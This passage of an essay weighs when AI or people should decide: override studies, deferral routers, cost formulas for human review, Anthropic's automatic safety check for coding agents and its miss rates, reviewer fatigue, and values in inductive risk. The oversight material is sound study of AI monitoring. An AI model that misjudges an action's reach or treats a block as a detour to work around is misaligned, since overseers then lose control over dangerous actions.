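The combination beat both parties in three of the seven datasets. In the other four the AI was stronger, and fewer than half of the overrides were right. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can erode people's readiness to correct it. A simpler explanation, based on their counts, is that the clinicians overruled the AI too often and chose which cases to overrule only a little better than chance. In those four datasets they kept their original answer in 68 to 87 per cent of disagreements, so they had hardly lost their readiness to correct the AI. Their overrides were right 39 to 49 per cent of the time, compared with 32 to 44 per cent if they had picked disagreements at random. They would have done better by accepting the AI's answer every time, as the track-record argument predicts.

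With the colorectal lesions, the clinicians deferred to the AI in slightly more than half of the disagreements and were right about four fifths of the time when they did not. Here the total-evidence view did better than either simple policy because the clinicians could tell, to some extent, when they were right. The comparison is limited because these studies were not designed as a single controlled experiment. The AI was simulated in all four datasets without synergy, whereas two of the three with synergy used a real one. Clinicians may learn a real system's weak points in ways that a simulation does not allow.

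### What 420 papers show on average

Seven datasets are a small sample. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) draws on a far larger one. It is a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear. The agents screened 15,495 records and found 420 papers that reported experiments with generative AI and met the criteria. From these they extracted 1,955 effect sizes, each comparing people working with AI against people working alone.

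The measure is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Average augmentation, the gain of people with AI over people alone, was 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of those without it. Only 171 of the effects came from experiments that had also tested the AI by itself. In those, average synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18), meaning that the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

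The same researchers had found this pattern in their 2024 study, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It covered 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, and estimated effects of 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that most of those experiments predate the leading language models and that many used simple classifiers. The 2026 follow-up to the 2024 study partly addresses that objection, because it includes only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis. But it is limited to peer-reviewed studies, and peer review takes time, so the systems tested are still older than those now in use.

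Relative ability made the biggest difference to augmentation. People gained far more from AI when it was better than they were at the task, which happened mainly in decision tasks. In creation tasks, such as writing, the two were about equally good. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the benefit comes from people adopting a better source's answers. The combination also did better, compared with both the person alone and the stronger party, when the person and the AI handled different subtasks.

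Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as suggestions for future experiments, because they tested each feature separately, did not correct for the number of comparisons, and could not rule out that studies which divided the work also differed in other ways. Results also varied widely. About 93 per cent of the variation in augmentation, and 94 per cent of that in synergy, reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. An average of −0.35 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular hospital. In the seven clinical datasets, results varied a lot even within one profession.

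Some doubts remain about augmentation because small experiments reported larger gains than big ones. This can happen when small experiments with disappointing results stay unpublished, although a standard check found no missing studies. The synergy result is more robust than it may seem, since removing the outliers shrank the loss to 0.20 but didn't reverse it. But the benchmark for synergy is demanding because it uses the score of whichever party did better in the experiment, and part of that score will sometimes be luck. A manager has to choose between a person and an AI before seeing how they score.

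AI agents also read the papers. The researchers had a model from a different company recheck samples of 30 papers. Its decisions matched 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers, and it found no incorrect effect sizes. The researchers describe these checks as small.

In these experiments, letting the better party decide worked better on average than having the two deliberate together. But which party is better can vary from case to case, and a rule that assigns decisions accordingly can do better than either party alone.

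### Sending each case to the better judge

Suppose a hospital sees equal numbers of routine and unusual cases. The AI is right on 90 per cent of the routine cases and 60 per cent of the unusual ones. The clinician is right on 75 per cent of the routine cases and 80 per cent of the unusual ones. Overall, the AI is right 75 per cent of the time and the clinician 77.5 per cent, so if the hospital gave every decision to whichever had the better overall record, it would choose the clinician. If it sent routine cases to the AI and unusual cases to the clinician, 85 per cent of the decisions would be right, even though neither had become more accurate.

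In practice, a rule will sometimes send a case to the weaker party, who is right 67.5 per cent of the time on average (75 per cent for routine cases and 60 for unusual ones). If the rule errs one time in five, the hospital gets 81.5 per cent of cases right (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 67.5). The rule does better than the clinician alone as long as it errs less than about 43 per cent of the time, so assigning cases by coin toss would be worse than leaving them all to the clinician.

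Computer scientists call the method learning to defer. A program called a router examines each case x and sends it to the person when

E(person's loss | x) + β < E(AI's loss | x)

where the losses measure how bad each party's errors are and β is the cost of asking the person. If every error costs 1, the clinician's expected loss on an unusual case is 0.2 and the AI's is 0.4. The hospital should therefore ask him only if his time costs less than a fifth of an error. On routine cases it should not ask him even if he works for nothing.

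The idea grew out of programs that could decline to answer when their confidence was low. Low confidence alone is a poor reason to pass on a case, since the person who receives it may do even worse. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained a program to consider how well the person would handle each case before passing it on. Training a router is difficult because it learns by making small adjustments to its scores, and most of these don't change where any case goes, so the number of errors stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the number of errors with a smooth substitute and proved that a router that does as well as possible on the substitute also makes the best possible choices. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026)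 includes a guarantee of this kind for any number of experts, each with a fee.

Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to medical images with CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). CoDoC learns from past cases which of an AI's scores have been more reliable than the clinicians' opinion, and leaves the other cases to the clinicians. On data from a British breast-screening programme, it produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two clinicians, missed no more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. The researchers tested it on past scans with known outcomes, so no patient's care depended on it.

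A router needs more information than each party's overall accuracy. Campagner and colleagues cite a result by Peng and colleagues that rules based only on overall accuracy cannot in general achieve synergy, and another by De Toni and colleagues that finding the ideal router is computationally infeasible in general. Routing also loses whatever the party that does not receive the case could have contributed. A clinician who saw the AI's opinion on every unusual case might do better than 80 per cent.

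### Is it worth showing people the AI's answer?

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how much that would add. They paid 1,501 people recruited online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, with a bonus for accuracy. Each person saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so that about 70 per cent of the statements rated 70 per cent likely were true. They used the results to work out how often people are right at each level of AI confidence, and then to predict how other arrangements would perform.

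| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People decide everything, without AI | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything, told only whether a statement is likely false, uncertain or likely true | 73.2% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% |

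In the best arrangement, the AI settles every statement that it rates below 33 or above 69 per cent, and people settle the rest. When the AI's estimate was 50 per cent, no better than a guess, people were right 62 per cent of the time. But showing people the AI's estimates for these uncertain statements added just 0.3 percentage points to accuracy. The researchers then tested five of the arrangements on new participants. The accuracy of each came within 1.6 percentage points of its prediction, and the top two were statistically indistinguishable.

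These results bear on the dispute between Raz's followers and their critics. A perfectly rational person who sees the AI's estimate can never do worse than the AI on average, because she can always copy it. For her the total-evidence view is correct, and a designer would never need to take a case away from her. But the participants did worse than the AI whenever it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues attributed this almost entirely to the participants' overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves. Participants gave the AI's estimate about the right weight, but 29 per cent of the statements they declared definitely false were true. They also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50 per cent, though this reduced their accuracy only slightly.

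Letting the AI's verdict replace human judgment where the AI was confident therefore worked better than asking people to weigh that verdict. This supports pre-emption as a policy for fallible people, even if an ideal reasoner would not follow it. It's less clear how far the finding extends to experts, because the participants were members of the public. They could also search the web, while GPT-4o could not, and they reported using outside sources for 64 per cent of the statements. Some of the apparent human contribution may therefore have come from web searches.

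### When expertise shifts

A router that worked well last year can lower accuracy this year if the AI has improved. Suppose the hospital installs a better AI that is right on 95 per cent of routine cases and 85 per cent of unusual ones. The old rule still sends unusual cases to the clinician, who is right on 80 per cent of them. If half the cases are unusual, the hospital scores 87.5 per cent overall. That is better than last year, but the AI alone would score 90 per cent.

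Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of such an upgrade in their own setting. If GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before. But it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They didn't run a new experiment for this estimate; they assumed that people would respond to a given level of AI confidence as they had in 2024.

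If the clinician's accuracy on unusual cases also changes, falling from 80 to 55 per cent, overall accuracy under the old rule is 72.5 per cent, below the 75 per cent that the original AI achieves alone. Routing might itself cause such a fall by depriving him of routine practice. Margondai and colleagues discuss an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues in which experienced endoscopists working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Critics note that the patients in the two periods differed and that only nineteen endoscopists took part, so the loss of skill remains unproven.

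Even a person whose skills stay the same may misjudge a new caseload. In the fact-checking experiment, 65 per cent of all statements were true, but the share fell to 57 per cent among those that people would receive without the AI's estimate. Someone who still assumed the old proportion would accept too many falsehoods. Agarwal and colleagues criticise earlier work on routing for ignoring this effect, and they told participants the new proportion in the arrangement without estimates.

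The usual theory assumes fixed experts and trains only the router. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the harder problem in which the experts vary and the router has to keep learning. A hospital could do something similar by occasionally sending routine cases to the clinician and unusual ones to the AI, and comparing the results. This would cause some extra errors, since those cases would go to whichever party the hospital estimates is weaker at them. But without such checks, the hospital would not learn how the AI now performs on unusual cases, because the AI would never receive them.

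All of this requires somebody to establish who was right, which can be difficult even for plain facts. When Agarwal and colleagues reviewed 50 of their statements, they disagreed with the official label on three and could not settle another three. For the patient's choice between fourteen hard months and eight easier ones, no later event will show which answer was correct. The hospital could still train a router on a measurable outcome, such as months of survival. The router would then learn to send the choice to whichever party's decisions best prolong life, and it would count the patient's preference for going home as an error.

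## How should the cost of a mistake change who decides?

The routing examples so far treated every error as equally bad, which no hospital should do. If the pipeline books a scan for the wrong day, a receptionist can move the appointment, but if it orders ten times the right dose of a chemotherapy drug, the patient may die. Letting a person decide reduces the expected harm only if it prevents mistakes, so the case for doing so depends on how good the person is at the task as well as on how harmful a mistake could be.

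### What makes a mistake severe

People tend to conflate several things when they call a mistake severe: how large the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, how many people it affects, who bears it, and how soon somebody would notice.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists reversibility among the factors that determine impact. An agent that schedules meetings can reschedule them, but one that emails outsiders can't take back what it sent. Actions that create obligations, such as signing a contract or making a sale, are also hard to undo. Even a reversible action can be corrected only if someone finds the error in time. People discover a wrong appointment when the patient turns up, but they may never discover a wrong choice between chemotherapy and comfort care, because nobody sees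 how the alternative would have turned out.

The number of people a mistake affects matters more with software than with staff. A clinician's blind spot harms his own patients, but a fault in a prognosis agent recurs for every similar patient in every hospital that uses it. The people harmed are also often not the ones who save money by skipping a check.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, combines several of these factors in one scale. It grades harm by Anthropic's coding agent from 0 (a fully reversible change on the user's own machine) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company). A single score can hide the difference between a small permanent loss, which calls for a check beforehand, and a large repairable one, for which fast detection afterwards may be enough.

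### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing an action before it happens is worth the cost when

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is a mistake, r the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, L the loss from a mistake that goes through, and c the cost of the review. Suppose p is 2 per cent and a review costs 5, in the same units as the loss. If the reviewer catches 90 per cent of mistakes, review pays once the loss exceeds about 278. If the reviewer catches 13.6 per cent, as paid testers did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, the loss has to exceed about 1,840. The same rule applies whether the reviewer is a person or another program.

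Each part of severity changes L, the average loss from a mistake. Suppose a prescribing error costs 50 to correct if a pharmacist spots it in time and 5,000 otherwise. If the pharmacist spots nine in ten, the average loss is 545, and the hospital should pay for the 90 per cent reviewer as well. If the pharmacist spots 99 in 100, the average loss falls to about 100, and the earlier review is no longer worth paying for. The answer also depends on whose losses the hospital counts. If a mistake costs a patient 2,000 and the hospital only 200 in complaints and compensation, a hospital that counts only its own losses will skip a review it ought to carry out.

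Review can be expensive. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer service agent, against 20 to 25 per cent for the model's usage charges. This is a consultancy's estimate for one kind of work. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds that the cost of an approval gate depends on how often cases reach it. If each review costs 5 and the average case reaches the gate four times, review costs 20 per case.

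*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) turns the comparison into a formula for how much an agent should do alone. Let a be the share of its actions that nobody reviews, and h the expected harm from one of them, which is p × L. The average cost per action is then

c(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa)

where β measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. In the hospital, for example, a mistake by the records agent distorts the forecast, and the forecast distorts the plan. If errors do not spread, β is zero and the best policy is all or nothing: review everything if h exceeds c, and otherwise review nothing. If they do spread, a mixture can be best, with

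a = (c − h) / (2βh)

With β at 1.5, an agent should take all its actions alone if its expected harm is below a quarter of the cost of a review. The share it should take alone falls to 78 per cent when expected harm is 30 per cent of that cost, to 8 per cent when it is 80 per cent, and to zero once it exceeds the cost. The formula assumes that a review catches every mistake and that all actions are alike, so it gives the number of actions to review but not which ones. To choose those, the hospital has to go back to p, r and L for each kind of action.

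### Wrong refusals, delay and fatigue

Reviewers also stop actions that should have gone ahead, and everyone waits while they make up their minds. Let f be the share of sound actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks, F the cost of each wrong block, and d the cost of the delay. Review then pays when

p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F + d

If the reviewer in the earlier example wrongly blocks 3 per cent of sound actions at a cost of 100 each, and the delay costs 2, the loss at which review becomes worthwhile rises from 278 to about 552. When treatment is urgent, the delay term d alone can outweigh everything else.

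Wrongly blocking ordinary actions and missing dangerous ones trade off against each other, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows. The company built an automatic check in two stages. A quick first filter wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. A slower second stage then reconsidered the flagged actions, which cut wrong blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17 per cent. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the second stage is an improvement only if a missed danger does less than about 780 times as much harm as a wrong block. Anthropic limits the harm from a wrong block by having the agent look for another route instead of stopping work.

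Because most actions are harmless, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a check which wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions raises 10,000 false alarms for every million of them. If the check also caught 1,000 dangerous actions, about ten in eleven alarms would be false.

All those alarms go to the same few people, whose attention is limited. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything up to a certain number of cases and then becomes steadily less reliable. An AI model scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk, and Turan varied how many went to the reviewer. With a reviewer who could handle 25 cases before tiring, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent for review, but only 42 per cent got through when 64 per cent of actions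 were sent. In terms of the rule, each trivial case sent for review lowers r for the serious ones. The result follows from an assumed pattern of fatigue, not from observing people, and the high failure rates partly reflect a deliberately difficult set of actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each reviewer's load and, when the queue exceeds the cap, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers.

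### High stakes and a less accurate person

The rule applies to adding a second check, not to handing the decision to a person, which higher stakes can make a worse choice. Suppose the AI gets 2 per cent of doses wrong and the clinician gets 5 per cent wrong. If each error causes a loss of 1,000, the expected loss per dose is 20 with the AI and 50 with the clinician. If each error causes a loss of 100,000, the expected losses are 2,000 and 5,000. The extra expected loss from choosing the clinician therefore rises from 30 to 3,000. Turan makes the same point about bank fraud, where the truth eventually comes out, so a bank can measure both parties against it and use the better predictor.

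A better argument for letting the person decide is that the person and the AI may make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose the AI's errors are rarer but cause an average loss of 4,000, because some of them are bizarre, while the clinician's cause an average loss of 1,000. The expected loss is then 80 for the AI and 50 for the clinician, so the hospital should prefer the clinician despite his lower accuracy. But the hospital would need to measure these losses rather than rely on a general feeling that machines fail strangely.

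The case for giving the person a veto is stronger when the stakes are high. Campagner and colleagues' finding that overrides help only if more than half of them are right assumes that all errors are equally bad. If letting a harmful action through is k times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a veto is worthwhile when more than one in k + 1 vetoes is right, leaving aside the reviewer's time. Turan sets k at 50 for the most dangerous actions, so about one right veto in 51 would be enough, which even a mediocre judge could manage.

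But the argument works only where stopping does little harm. A coding agent that needs permission to delete a database can usually wait for someone to review the request. Refusing chemotherapy could shorten a patient's life by six months, and approving it could take away months she would have spent at home, so neither choice is a safe default.

Anthropic still says that its automatic check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Its paid testers performed poorly, but this is consistent with that advice if infrastructure reviewers see few cases and have time to examine each one. Some people would keep a human check even if it caught nothing. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a column by a software executive, accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even when people rarely intervene, and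 some military and medical rules reserve decisions for people on similar grounds. These reasons for making a person answerable for a decision do not make that person better at deciding.

### Sorting decisions in advance

Most organisations will sort decisions into types rather than work out p, r and L for every action. In *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026) proposed a matrix that sorts decisions by ambiguity (how much the data leave the answer open) and risk (how bad a wrong answer would be). The paper's examples come from One New Zealand, a telecommunications company with more than fifty AI agents.

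| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts; a person watches for patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within set limits; people handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI experiment together | Drafting campaign ideas |
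| Strategic | High | High | People lead; AI gathers data and recommends | Balancing the network's power use against service |

The second row fits the argument about accuracy. High risk alone is not enough reason to have a person make each decision if the answer is clear and the AI is reliable. Leaders at One New Zealand decided that the company must never quote a customer a wrong price, and used this rule to determine which customer decisions needed a person. They also tested each AI agent on small groups of customers first.

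The matrix is weaker on who bears the harm. Sebastian and colleagues define high risk by financial, operational or reputational impact, which falls mostly on the company. The patient's choice between fourteen hard months and eight easier ones would count as strategic, and the matrix gives such decisions to "human executive sponsors", a group that would not include her. The evidence is thirty interviews that a company-funded research centre conducted with 27 executives at nine companies. The interviews show how managers think about the problem, but the researchers did not test whether companies that use the matrix make fewer or less serious mistakes.

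IMDA describes how Dayos, a business-software company, sorts its IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60 per cent of requests alone, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates. It classes all the requests that the agent handles alone as fully reversible, which is doubtful for access requests because withdrawing access granted by mistake does not undo what the wrong person has already read.

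Both schemes start from the type of decision, but autonomy can also depend on the agent's record. Researchers, AI developers and government bodies at an international exchange on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 made this a principle of human oversight. Under the principle, people decide at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and operators can relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. The participants drew on company documents, government frameworks and published research, and treated agreement among these sources as a sign of good practice. They described their findings as exploratory, and agreement among companies that sell agents is weak evidence that the principle prevents harm.

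If an agent completes n actions without a mistake, a standard statistical rule of thumb lets us be 95 per cent confident that p, its chance of a mistake per action, is below about 3/n. Dropping a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of mistakes and costs 5 per action makes sense when p is below 5/(0.9 × L), where L is the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs 1,000, showing that p is low enough takes about 540 faultless actions in a row. If it costs a million, it takes about 540,000, and somebody has to check every one of them. An agent can therefore earn the right to reset passwords fairly quickly, but it might never earn the right to make the most serious decisions this way, particularly if each new version of the model has to start again.

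### When nobody knows the numbers

There may be no useful record for the worst mistakes. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test its check on, so the measured miss rate of 17 per cent could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The miss rate on its 1,000 artificial cases was lower, at 5.7 per cent, but those cases covered only attempts to leak data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testers cannot list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that most organisations could not afford thorough testing anyway.

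Sometimes it is clear whether a review is worthwhile even when the probability of a catastrophe is uncertain. Suppose the catastrophe would cost ten million and its probability is between one in a million and one in a thousand. A review that costs 5 and catches 90 per cent of mistakes is worth its cost across the whole range. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 per cent, the answer depends on the unknown probability, p. In that case, reducing the loss, L, is safer than arguing about p. For example, a pharmacist can set a maximum dose that no agent can exceed, which limits the damage whether overdoses would have been common or rare.

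Estimates of how severe a mistake would be can be unreliable, especially when they come from AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8 per cent of agent actions appeared irreversible, but it relied on the company's own model, Claude, to score the risks. Anthropic also reports that agents misjudge how much an action could affect (its "blast radius"), for instance by mistaking a shared system for a test copy. Using a different judge may not solve the problem, because ratings can also depend on the judge's attitude to risk. When Turan had one AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one classed 45 of the 125 actions as safe and the pragmatic one 87.

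Organisations can instead base severity ratings on features that the agent does not assess, such as whether it can change a database or only read it, and whether its messages go outside the organisation. This is cruder and will send some harmless actions for review, but an agent that misunderstands its situation cannot lower the rating by mistake. Dayos did this only in part, since its staff scored each type of request in advance but the agent still judges how urgent and complex each request is.

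Individually harmless steps can also do serious damage together. The records agent leaves out the nurse's note about the patient's fear of dying on a ward. The planning agent drops comfort care from a list of options, and the orchestrator reserves a bed. Anyone could reverse each step, and none would justify a review costing 5, but together they remove the patient's choice. Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent could not capture such cases, because the researchers judged every action in isolation. One remedy is to apply the rule to the whole sequence and review it before its last reversible step. Anthropic's check, for example, treats a chain of linked commands as a single action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reserves AI judges for cases like this, in which no single record contains the evidence, although such a judge would make errors of its own.

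Repetition causes a similar problem. If 2 per cent of an agent's actions are mistakes that cost 50 each, the expected loss is 1 per action, too little to justify a review that costs 5. Over 10,000 actions, the expected loss is 10,000. Reviewing a random 200 of them would cost 1,000 and, with a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of mistakes, would have a 97 per cent chance of exposing at least one. If the mistakes share a cause, the hospital can then fix that cause for everyone. The simple rule leaves out this benefit because it counts only the mistake that a review prevents in the action reviewed.

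Finally, some decisions happen too fast for anyone to review. IMDA warns that agents may act before any oversight mechanism can detect and prevent harm. A person asked to approve such actions would either delay everything or approve without looking. People can still decide beforehand what the agent may do and what should make it stop automatically. They can also have it take a reversible step first, such as suspending a payment instead of cancelling it, which gives a person time to make the irreversible decision. Where no such step exists, people make their last decision when they set the agent's limits, so those limits deserve the scrutiny that people can't give to each action.

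## Can value judgments be separated from factual ones?

One attractive way to divide decision rights is to have the AI settle the facts and people settle the values. In the hospital, the prognosis agent would estimate survival at fourteen months with chemotherapy and eight with comfort care, and the patient would choose. The hospital could then keep buying better forecasting software without handing it any choice about how patients spend their last months.

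Many designs assume that value judgments can be separated from factual ones. COMPAS, a program that American judges use, scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its guide for practitioners describes five steps: assessment, interpretation, planning, implementation and evaluation. Johnson points out in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that this model uses the program only for assessment and leaves the rest to practitioners. Chemical regulation similarly separates assessing a risk from managing it. *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, a study of research on the toxic chemicals called dioxins, concluded that even the assessment cannot be free of values.

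Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, discusses two good reasons to separate value judgments from factual ones. If experts' values shape their findings, those values restrict other people's choices without their consent. Values are also not evidence, since wanting a patient to live longer does not make it more likely that she will.

### How sure is sure enough?

The main objection is the argument from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim that the evidence does not prove. Rudner gave its best-known version in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies one, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People should demand far more certainty before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before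 accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

For a decision about treatment, the required level of certainty follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, F the harm of a false alarm (treating someone who is healthy) and M the harm of a miss (not treating someone who is ill). The expected harm is (1 − p) × F with treatment and p × M without it, so it is right to treat when

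p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is a 10 per cent chance of disease. If they are equally bad, it is 50 per cent. A patient with a 30 per cent chance would be treated under the first threshold but not the second, although the prediction is the same. Software that reports only "disease" or "no disease" must apply a threshold, and whoever set it also decided how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, perhaps without noticing.

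*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of ordering another test when the probability of disease is too high to withhold treatment but too low to begin it. If a test gives the right answer for 90 per cent of people with the disease and 90 per cent of those without it, a positive result raises a patient's probability from 30 to 79 per cent, and a negative one lowers it to about 5 per cent. With either result, the 10 and 50 per cent thresholds lead to the same decision. People who disagree about values need to resolve their disagreement only for patients whose probability stays between those thresholds.

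### Judgments inside the evidence

Rudner's argument concerned the point at which scientists accept a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, used experiments on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats to show that the same problem arises earlier. Researchers must first choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as an effect. A strict level produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, so it favours the industries that would pay for regulation over the people it would protect. A larger experiment would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

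Researchers then have to classify what they see. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from one influential experiment in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 seven experts could not agree and settled the matter by majority vote. Their count led Maine to relax its rules. A pathologist will tend to understate the danger by treating every borderline growth as harmless, or overstate it by treating them all as cancer. Hiding each rat's dose would normally help, but the higher doses had also caused liver damage that the pathologists could recognise on the slides.

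Douglas argues that values help to determine how much evidence is enough but are not evidence themselves, so researchers may not simply believe whatever would have the best consequences. A pathologist may consider the harm each kind of error would do when deciding how to treat borderline slides, but she must not let a wish for stricter rules lead her to see a tumour. The same limit should apply to a prognosis agent. If it raised an estimate from 30 to 60 per cent because a miss would be terrible, and a clinician then applied a 10 per cent threshold for the same reason, together they would count that harm twice.

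### Reporting only the probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used Rudner's premise to argue against his conclusion. If accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, he argued, scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine, probably free of active virus, that a doctor might want to give to a child and a vet to a monkey. The same probability could be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so no single verdict on the batch can suit both, and holding everyone to the doctor's stricter standard would be wrong for the vet. If scientists report the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply a threshold that suits the case.

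Rudner had anticipated this proposal, and replied that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. He has a point, because a forecaster can be 30 per cent confident without first concluding anything about her own confidence. But *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) quotes the philosopher Daniel Steel's argument that probabilities depend on accepting data, background knowledge and a statistical model. Eric Winsberg made a related argument about climate models, and Wendy Parker replied that he exaggerated how much social values influence the estimates.

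How much this matters varies from case to case. If two reasonable models put the patient's probability at 28 and 32 per cent, the choice of model makes no difference under either threshold. If they put it at 5 and 30 per cent, the choice of model determines whether a clinician with a 10 per cent threshold treats her.

Dressel concludes that an ideal reasoner who updates probabilities perfectly would not have to rely on moral or political values, though sometimes it should. But Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that real people who advise policymakers have to make value judgments for practical reasons. Jeffrey admitted that his proposal faced great practical difficulties and bore no resemblance to ordinary science, where textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without giving their probabilities.

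Some philosophers still defend keeping values out of scientific inference. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that inductive risk shows only that science is fallible, and that disputes over evidence become harder to resolve when social values enter them. They also distinguish between judging evidence sufficient for science and judging it sufficient for action. Their defence is stronger for a research field that can wait for more data than for a hospital pipeline that has to produce a plan for a patient this week.

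### Costs built into a trained model

Developers of machine learning programs could in principle follow Jeffrey's advice, since many programs can produce probabilities. Johnson objects that most programs in use go further and classify people or cases, so limiting them to probabilities would exclude much of what they do.

Karaca examined how such classifiers come to contain value judgments. In one of his examples, a bank wants a program that accepts or rejects credit applications. The program multiplies facts about the applicant, such as income and savings, by a set of weights, adds up the results and accepts anyone whose total exceeds a threshold. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and the threshold to minimize the total cost of errors on past applications. Someone must first decide how costly it is to reject a good customer compared with accepting a bad one. Changing the ratio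 between these two costs can produce a different program from the same data.

Treating false alarms and missed cases as equally bad is also a choice. It means optimizing the algorithm for overall accuracy, which can be a poor goal when one outcome is rare. If one patient in a hundred has cancer, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99 per cent accurate but finds no cancers.

Even on Karaca's account, how well the program fits the test data is a matter of fact once people have chosen those data and a suitable measure. Whether the fit is good enough depends on what the program is for. A program that outputs probabilities preserves more of Jeffrey's division, because its users can change the threshold after training. But its estimates will rarely be equally accurate across the whole range, and a hospital that treats patients whose estimated probability is above 10 per cent needs accuracy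 around 10 per cent more than around 50.

Not every technical decision is a moral one. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg finds some arguments for the opposite view too hasty, because engineers often have good reasons for a design that concern only how well it learns from data. He agrees, however, that applying those reasons in practice inevitably brings in other values.

COMPAS shows how hard it can be to find a neutral design. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 uses of the program and found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers then proved that three reasonable standards of fairness conflict: a score should mean the same in every group, groups should have equal rates of false alarms, and they should have equal rates of misses. The invented example below shows why. In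 both groups, 60 per cent of people with a high score reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those with a low score.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with a high score | 500 | 200 |
| People with a low score | 500 | 800 |
| People who reoffend | 400 | 280 |
| High scores among those who do not reoffend | 33% | 11% |
| Low scores among those who do reoffend | 25% | 57% |

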